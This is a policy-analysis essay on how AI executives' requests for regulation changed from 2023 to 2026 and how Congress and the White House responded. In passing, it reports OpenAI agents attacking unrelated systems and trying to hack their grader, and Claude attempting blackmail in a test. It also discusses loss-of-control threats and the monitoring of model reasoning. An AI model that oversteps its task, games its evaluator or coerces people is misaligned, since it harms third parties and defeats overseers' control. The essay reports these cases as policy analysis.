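In 2023 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each asked the Senate to impose mandatory controls on the kind of AI their companies build. In 2025 Altman told senators that compulsory vetting would be "disastrous", and Anthropic asked for little more than disclosure. By the autumn of 2026 both companies wanted binding rules again. Throughout this period they described AI as increasingly close and capable, so the nearness of the technology cannot by itself explain what they asked for.

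### OpenAI: licences, then infrastructure, then national rules

Altman testified to Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency would also have audited models. Licensing is about the strictest tool a regulator has, because a company needs permission before it acts and the regulator does not have to prove harm afterwards.

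Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) while President Trump was in office, which means before 20 January 2029. He acknowledged that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told another Senate hearing that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

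Altman described three trends behind this confidence. A model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence multiplies the cost. The price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. Computers now overtake humans on a new test in one or two years, down from about 20. Altman said the economic value of each step in intelligence rises even faster than its cost, so he asked for more chips, energy and data centres: "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." He proposed no rule for AI developers in his written testimony.

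When senators questioned him, Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" and said he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

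By July 2026, in a *Financial Times* article that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises, Altman was proposing a new American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance.

In September Lehane asked Congress to impose mandatory national requirements on the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, including common tests, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents. He wanted a law before Congress adjourned and an agreement among governments on when development should slow or stop. Until a national law passed, OpenAI would support state bills, including some it had earlier declined to endorse. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in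 capabilities".

Lehane's forecast was milder than Altman's. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without people, "is not happening today", although AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI had made its boldest forecast to Congress when it wanted the fewest rules, and it made this more careful one when it wanted more regulation.

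### Anthropic: tests, then disclosure, then a speed limit

On 25 July 2023 Amodei gave Blumenthal's subcommittee a forecast based partly on arithmetic. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by nearly 6 a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and by 20 at the high end (5 × 2 × 2), or by about 180 to 8,000 over three years. That range is very wide, and it measures the inputs to AI, not what AI can do. To connect the two, Amodei relied on his experience since 2018 of repeatedly seeing models improve smoothly as the inputs grew.

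Amodei grouped the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. Bias, copyright and misinformation were already in the news. The danger that people would lose control of AI was real in his view, but too distant and abstract to legislate on directly. He therefore urged senators to focus on the next two to three years, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether models could supply the expert knowledge that makes biological attacks difficult. Models at the time supplied some of it, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that they would supply the rest within two to three years if nobody added safeguards. This timeline was well chosen for winning support for a law, because the danger was close enough to worry senators but still left Congress time to prepare.

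Amodei recommended tighter security for chips and models, and more money for the science of testing. His main proposal was to require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, with NIST in charge. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

Fifteen months later, Anthropic thought the danger was closer but asked for less regulation. *The case for targeted regulation*, which it published on 31 October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months and noted that the best models had gone from solving 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems to 49 per cent in a year. Amodei had wanted tests that a model must pass, but Anthropic now wanted companies to publish their safety plans and the results of their own risk evaluations, with some way to check their accuracy. It also wanted government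 to give companies an incentive to write good plans, but left the method open. Anthropic preferred a federal law but suggested the states as a backstop because it feared that Congress would be too slow. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it again asked governments to enforce transparency about safety plans.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Yet his policy request was mild. He favoured "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones, partly because he thought the loudest warnings of 2023 and 2024 had caused a political backlash.

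Amodei asked for stricter regulation in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends lasted another year or two, and that transparency alone was no longer enough. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He attributed the change to evidence from the previous few months, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to threaten banks and infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) published a framework the same month, addressed mainly to the federal government.

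Amodei slightly oversimplifies this history. In the June essay he says Anthropic concluded that transparency was the right approach for 2023 and 2024, because rules written before the risks took shape might have missed them. But in July 2023 he had asked the Senate for compulsory tests with a pass mark. The June 2026 proposal looks more like a return to that first position, with a stronger agency, than the next stage of a plan.

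In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading the agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

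The essay set out the three-step plan that Karpf criticised, beginning with outside evaluators who would have the same access as employees. Amodei also wrote that he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to learn much from. He compared spending the extra time studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could be useful for work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

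On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally. Government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

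Amodei's position on preemption has changed too. In 2024 Anthropic said that a federal law could override state rules. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His argument about rival powers has barely changed. In 2023 he told senators that giving up the technology would hand it to adversaries, and in November 2026 he rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He cites the race with China as a reason not to stop, but has never used it to argue against regulation.

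### Hassabis, Musk and the executives who object

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July 2026 for a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the federal government oversees. Companies would submit models for review voluntarily at first, but review could later become a condition of selling in the American market. According to Axios, the three rivals disagree mainly about who should make the final decision. Amodei would let a federal agency block a model from the start, Hassabis would begin with an industry-funded body, and Altman favours an international forum.

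Elon Musk's record is the hardest to connect to a particular policy. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and founded his AI company, xAI, the same year. In an April 2024 interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within one or two years. Karpf notes that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Parekh says the same of Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Endorsing someone else's essay commits a speaker to little, and it doesn't show which of the essay's three steps the speaker would accept.

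Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, disagreed. His main intervention came on 24 July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), when he argued that open models give American developers and cyber-defenders better tools. Anyone can download and modify an open model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models, but not for a general ban on such models.

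Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not deny that powerful AI is coming. On 28 July he described widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. Huang and Zuckerberg are also warning of a danger, but it is concentrated control, which a strict licensing agency would make worse. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft also expects rapid change, but he did not ask for legislation when he made his forecast about white-collar work in a newspaper interview in February 2026.

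| Speaker and date | How near | Framing | Request | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Ties the licence to capability, not to a date | Dangerous | Licences for the most capable models | A new federal agency |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Large-scale misuse in 2–3 years | Dangerous | Tests that models must pass before release | Congress, with NIST in charge |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Closer than a year earlier; act within 18 months | Dangerous | Published safety plans, with checks | Congress first, states as a backstop |
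| Altman, May 2025 | AGI before January 2029 | Transformative, with a race against authoritarian AI | Infrastructure; no compulsory vetting | Congress |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps 1–2 years | Dangerous; calls the transition "inevitable" | Limited rules for now | Governments in general |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Likely if trends last 1–2 more years | Dangerous | Outside tests and power to block a release | A federal agency like the FAA |
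| Hassabis, July 2026 | No date in Axios | Dangerous | Reviews that start as voluntary | A standards body that industry funds |
| Huang, July 2026 | No date in Axios | Competition | Support for open models | Washington |
| Zuckerberg, July 2026 | No date in Axios | Transformative | Wide access to superintelligence | Washington |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Agents do research tasks of several days | All three framings | Mandatory national requirements | Congress, with states in the meantime |
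| Amodei, September 2026 | Catastrophic agent swarm in 6–12 months | Dangerous | Slower progress, with evaluators inside companies | Companies, then governments, then China |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Already in the "most treacherous stretch" | Dangerous, but open to choice | Five principles, including a wait before AI improves AI | Congress, with states free to go further |

### Capability, government and money

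Altman wanted fewer rules in 2025 than in 2023, even though OpenAI's models had improved enormously and he had become more confident about AGI, so growing capability does not explain the company's shift. Over the same period, the presidency had passed from Joe Biden, who had ordered new safeguards, to Donald Trump, who wanted to remove barriers to AI. ChatGPT, which Altman told senators had been "a curiosity" when he first testified, had grown to more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had joined a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Axios reported in 2025 that the mood on Capitol Hill had turned against regulation and that companies were changing their positions to match.

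The other witnesses that day faced the same committee under the same president, and all of them endorsed NIST standards. Anthropic was also still asking governments to enforce transparency that year. So the politics of 2025 did not require Altman to go as far as he did. This suggests that his position reflected OpenAI's plans or his own opinion, but we can't tell which from one exchange.

Amodei has more or less admitted that politics shaped Anthropic's requests. In June 2026 he wrote that measures such as transparency and export controls were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". The timing fits, since Anthropic cut back its request in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks. In a post, Anthropic attributed that bill's failure to a lack of broad support. If companies ask for what they think they can get, their requests partly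 reflect what they expect legislators to accept, and a match between the requests and what legislators do does not prove that the companies persuaded anyone.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all published proposals for outside testing within about five weeks in June and July 2026. Their companies were in different commercial positions, so the fortunes of any single company don't explain the timing well. A shared cause is more likely, either the models' much greater hacking ability or the US government's two interventions to restrict or delay frontier models. The hacking ability prompted the interventions, so the two causes are nearly impossible to separate. A company facing improvised controls may prefer a written rule whether or not it has become more afraid of its models.

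Anthropic also had money at stake. The Decoder notes that Amodei's June essay came out the same month Anthropic filed draft papers for its share sale, and the same week it released Claude Fable 5. Karpf observes that by September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially. A company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. But AI capability, government pressure and Anthropic's commercial lead all grew during the same months, and any of them could explain Amodei's essay.

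Commercial interest better explains why executives differ from each other. NVIDIA sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI, and Huang opposes a slowdown. Meta has released many open models, and Zuckerberg wants them to spread. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and want rules that focus on testing those models before release. OpenAI is a partial exception because it also signed Huang's letter. Still, none of the executives has stated a view of the danger that would badly damage their own business.

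### Forecasts that have come due

In 2023, Amodei warned of dangers from AI between July 2025 and July 2026, mainly in biology but also in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity warning came true within that period. In June 2026 he could point to Mythos Preview, and by the end of July OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Whether the biology warning came true is less clear. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. But in June 2026, a month before the forecast period ended, Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The forecast also applied only if safeguards were missing, so the lack of an AI-assisted attack does not refute it.

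The eighteen months Anthropic had given governments to act ran out at the end of April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, so the date was a good estimate of when AI would become dangerous in practice. It worked less well as a deadline. No federal law of the kind Anthropic wanted existed by then, but Amodei did not conclude that the chance had gone, and he wrote new urgent proposals in June, September and November. When a deadline passes and new warnings follow, it is hard to judge whether the claim of a "closing window" was right, and legislators may start to discount it.

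Some forecasts were too early. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Fifteen months later he wrote that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a big change in how software is made but well short of his prediction. The deadline for Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human passed in April 2026 at the latest. In June 2026 Amodei, who is not a sceptic and sets a comparable bar for powerful AI, still placed it in the future.

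Altman gave the Senate one forecast for each year. For 2025 he promised tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents that could handle errands such as booking a doctor's appointment. OpenAI released both, although it has some control over whether forecasts about its own products come true. For 2026 Altman said AI might design experiments that lead to breakthroughs in climate, health and national security. The breakthroughs came, but the most striking were in mathematics. Axios reports that OpenAI credited an internal version of its Astra model with advances on ten major open problems. The deadlines have not passed for Altman's forecasts of useful robots in 2027 and AGI by the end of Trump's term, for Suleyman's forecast, which runs to the summer of 2027, or for Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm.

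The executives have been right about the direction of AI progress, though the dates they predicted have often been a few months to a year too early. A legislator who ignored them in 2023 because chatbots seemed trivial would have made a bigger mistake than one who believed them. However, in January 2026 Amodei said powerful AI was one to two years away, and five months later, in June, he said the same. That is compatible with honest uncertainty, since he gave a range and attached conditions both times, but also with a predicted date that keeps being pushed later.

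### Claims with something behind them

Most of these statements required little sacrifice from the speaker. Altman's 2023 request for licences would have burdened OpenAI only if Congress had acted on it, and in 2025 he was asking for help. But Lehane described real measures in September 2026. OpenAI monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work that it could not make safe, "as we have done before".

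Anthropic has accompanied its claims with the most actions. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and it was moving more than 100 others. Separately, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Some launches have already slipped.

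Six weeks matters because, as Amodei put it, American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless a law or an agreement also slows its rivals, Anthropic gives up part of its lead and gets nothing in return. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shorter of the two waits Amodei wants in law, a contrast also drawn by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if they become too burdensome.

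Several facts weaken the delay as a signal. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion. The delay could also help the company win back former allies who had turned against it. Prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. The shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise does not prove that the delay did the company no harm, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating all weekend, and any loss to rivals would appear only months later.

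The outside evaluators are probably more useful to a legislator than the delay, because their evidence doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. Anthropic committed in September to giving them employee-like access and had begun working with them by November. It had also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help. Amodei had described this acceleration in a September essay, and METR's estimate two months later provided an outside measure of it.

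Public statements leave out much of what executives tell governments. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said that Anthropic had already briefed officials on its biology research and that all of them had found the results "disquieting", and he offered senators a more detailed briefing in private. Axios reports that Altman's main subject at the White House in July 2026 was a preview of what Astra could do, before the public had seen it. Showing an official an unreleased model may be the most persuasive way to claim that powerful AI is near, and it leaves no transcript. The published record can show what a company wanted on a given date and whether it had wanted something else a year earlier, but not who believed the claim or whether an official who repeated it in a hearing had first heard it from an executive, an adviser or the news.

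## Case history: the US Congress and White House from 2023 to 2025

When Altman asked senators in May 2023 to license the most capable AI models, several of them liked the idea, but Congress had not passed a law on these frontier models by the end of 2025. The White House put some checks on AI companies under Joe Biden, then removed those checks under Donald Trump and tried to stop the states from adding their own.

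### A sympathetic Senate in May 2023

The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), reads as a friendly conversation. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the day "historic" because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, told senators that Altman's fears were visibly sincere. The informed-warning account predicts roughly this reaction, since Altman's request for regulation seemed to go against his company's interest.

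But most senators gave a different reason for acting. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do better with AI. Durbin, Chris Coons, Cory Booker and others said much the same. That lesson applies to any technology that spreads quickly, whether or not it is about to become superhuman. The harms the senators raised also mostly existed already. Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a post about queues at a Minnesota polling station, and it sent voters to an invented address. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks when AI imitated his songs. Near the end of the hearing, Altman said they had spent most of the day on current risks and asked for some time on the more capable systems to come.

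Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. This turned a warning about extinction into a subject that Congress knows how to discuss. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned that he had talked to Altman privately, and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". This is the hearing's clearest example of a legislator adopting the claim that powerful AI is near, and the private conversation may have influenced him more than the testimony did.

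The senators disagreed about what to do. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Peter Welch also wanted an agency, because he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, so he did not get the idea from Altman. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new agency if it did not have enough scientists. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

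Graham and Altman both wanted an agency, but they raised China as a difficulty in designing the rules. Graham said an international body would never work if it left China out. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman named the risk of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

### The licensing framework and the closed forums

Three weeks later Hawley circulated five principles for AI legislation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called AI a rare chance for the two parties to work together. In July, Amodei testified alongside Bengio and Russell at a hearing where Blumenthal said of the future, "It's here and now." *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell, reported "bipartisan unanimity" at the hearing about regulating AI.

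In early September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a two-page framework. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report serious incidents, and the body could audit the company. People harmed by AI could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The framework also covered export controls, disclosure of training data, labels on deepfakes and protections for children.

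The senators' framework included the oversight body Blumenthal wanted, with conflict-of-interest rules against capture, and the lawsuits Hawley wanted. The licence reflects Altman's influence, but the senators went well beyond his request. He had told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence and not for "what these models are capable of today", but the framework covered a model that OpenAI was already selling. Altman had also avoided committing to any particular rule on liability. The duties OpenAI had not asked for are some evidence against the capture account, although companies can tolerate an outline that never becomes a bill.

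Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on 12 September 2023 that regulation was certain and only its timing and content were open, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quotes him calling the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint". A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

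The day after Blumenthal's hearing, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a separate series of nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang attended the first. Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. Agreeing was easy because he did not ask what the role should be. Hawley stayed away and objected that senators were taking advice from the biggest technology companies in private.

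*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap in May 2024, after hearing from more than 150 experts at the forums. The roadmap recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and it included no draft legislation. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, a process that began with warnings had ended in a wave of enthusiasm. The process had also moved AI policy from a subcommittee with a regulatory outline to the party leadership, which had no such outline. Staff told Carvão and colleagues that leaders in both chambers controlled most AI policy.

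Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced at least 150 bills on AI. Only 17 got out of committee and none became law. The annual defence act included some AI provisions, but they dealt with things like training courses and pilot programmes. Congress was unusually unproductive overall and enacted about 3 per cent of the bills its members introduced. At that rate, four or five of the AI bills would have passed. The comparison is rough, because many laws that pass are minor and uncontroversial, but it suggests that general gridlock was only part of the reason the AI bills failed.

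Congressional staff gave Carvão and colleagues several other explanations. One said that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem" and finds it hard to act on a projection. Another thought members were afraid to back any single solution in case it had bad consequences. A third worried that in three years China would have overtaken the United States. Several described the industry's influence as decisive, and a former Senate staffer said that doing nothing suited the companies. The interviews were anonymous, and Carvão and colleagues use them to support their own proposal for industry and government to set standards together. Still, the staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate Congress's reluctance to act. The comment about needing a rupture also matches Birkland's findings on focusing events, and a forecast of danger, even from the head of OpenAI, was not such an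 event.

### Why the White House could act

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei's testimony, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test models for security risks before release, share information about those risks, protect their model weights and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Because the commitments were voluntary, the administration did not need a vote in Congress, but it also could not punish a company that broke them.

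Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. Carvão and colleagues note that it directed agencies to write safety standards and develop red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Its only firm requirement for frontier companies was that they report any training run using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold the European Union later chose, and share the results of safety tests with the government. Two days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models.

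The reporting rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, including the power to collect information for national defence. Biden could therefore act alone, using authority that Congress had granted for other purposes. A licensing law would have had to pass the Republican House, which had no speaker for most of that October, and would normally have needed 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

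Acting without Congress also limited what the president could do. No existing statute let him create a licensing agency, give citizens a new right to sue, or appropriate money for the AI Safety Institute, which congressional staff described as underfunded. The order therefore reflected his existing powers more than anything Altman or Amodei had requested. Critics still argued that its use of the Defense Production Act was an abuse of executive power.

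A week before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced AI models. Carvão and colleagues place the rule after a month of claims that powerful AI was near. Altman had written that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, had predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. But officials could hardly have drafted such a complicated rule in a month, and they had been tightening controls on chips for China since 2022, a policy that Amodei and Pottinger were defending. It is more likely that officials and the executives already agreed than that the claims led to the rule.

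Any president can revoke an executive order. In a poll taken when Biden signed his order on AI, 64 per cent of Republicans supported it, but the party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order that made "America's global AI dominance" the national policy. The party's objections in the platform were to regulation and to the order's provisions on bias and equity, so the order could be revoked without anyone refuting the executives' forecasts, on which it had partly rested.

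### The race hearing of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, which handles industry and trade. Its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, offered a choice between America's "history of entrepreneurial freedom" and "the command and control policies of Europe". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported almost no mention of catastrophic risks at the hearing. Much of his account is comic paraphrase, so it is good evidence of the subjects people raised but not of their exact words, except where he marks a quotation.

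Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about being "worried about Terminator and Skynet coming after us" and then asked each witness what government should do to "make sure we win this AI race". Democrats also accepted the idea of a race. Maria Cantwell wanted American chips and open AI systems to spread around the world and worried about the Chinese company Huawei, though she also pressed the witnesses on standards. Brian Schatz of Hawaii was one of the few to challenge the framing. He objected that nobody was proposing European-style rules and that the alternative seemed to be nothing. Altman replied that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

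In 2023 Altman told senators that he was not sure how long AGI would take. In 2025 his written testimony put it within Trump's term, but the senators discussed its dangers less than they had in 2023. If nearness alone led legislators towards regulation, they should have discussed the dangers more. Altman certainly gave the committee no reason to go back to licensing in 2025. But the president, the Senate majority and the committee had changed as well as Altman's request, so no one can say how much the change in his request contributed.

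### The ban on state AI laws

Within a week of the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Under the ban, no state could enforce any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", except laws that made AI easier to build or use. The committee proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones.

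Using a budget bill was tactical. The Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on the budget. Putting the ban into a large package also avoided a separate vote on it. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, after a debate mainly about taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said on 3 June that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

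In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, which gave it the necessary link to the budget. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, but she withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

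That margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, and other senators who liked the idea had no reason to go on record for a measure that was going to fail. The vote is therefore not evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI, though it does show that supporters could not assemble a majority for this version of the ban.

Blackburn said she opposed the ban because it could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She argued that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones. She had shown the same concern for creators in 2023, when she questioned Altman about songwriters, and Tennessee had since passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Hawley, who had wanted to let people harmed by AI sue, was another early Republican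 opponent. Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who led the Democratic opposition, described the ban as a gift to technology companies at the expense of consumers. Governors and attorneys general from both parties also lobbied against it, partly to defend their own authority.

As the futility account predicts, the ban's supporters invoked China. Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help Beijing win. The argument helped get the ban through the House, but in the Senate it lost to older concerns about children, artists and states' rights.

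The claim that powerful AI is near played a smaller part in the debate, on the side of those who opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Greene said on 3 June that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands could be dangerous. Amodei made a similar argument in the *New York Times* two days later, so she did not take it from his article, though she could have heard the idea in many other places. The argument suited her because it did not require any particular forecast. Legislators who expect AI to be harmless can doubt that a ten-year ban is wise, as can those who expect it to be superhuman.

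### Loss of control reaches a committee on China

Six days before the Senate vote, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said powerful AI could be buildable "by late 2026 or early 2027". Most members talked about why American AI must lead, the topic in the hearing's title, but several also asked about AI escaping human control, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

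Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said such testing helps reduce the risk. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI systems effectively write their own rules and would soon do their own research. Mark Beall, another witness, gave members a way to hold both concerns by distinguishing an ordinary race with China for economic and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence that everyone could lose.

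Dunn was responding to an experiment in which a model had used blackmail, and a legislator can ask about that without taking a view on when AGI will arrive. Anthropic had published the result, so the company still influenced the discussion, but through evidence that others could examine. Such evidence is closer to what would persuade the sceptical senator in the earlier calculation, who wanted more than an executive's word.

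Clark was more cautious about rules than some of his questioners. When a member asked whether companies should have to accept testing by outsiders, Clark said it was too early and that government and industry first needed to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. On that timetable, the tests would have been ready around June 2026, leaving Congress six to nine months to make them compulsory before Clark expected powerful AI to arrive. In the previous two years, Congress had passed none of its 150 AI bills. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, raised the problem of a patchwork of state laws. Clark preferred a federal framework but warned that blocking state laws without one would leave a vacuum.

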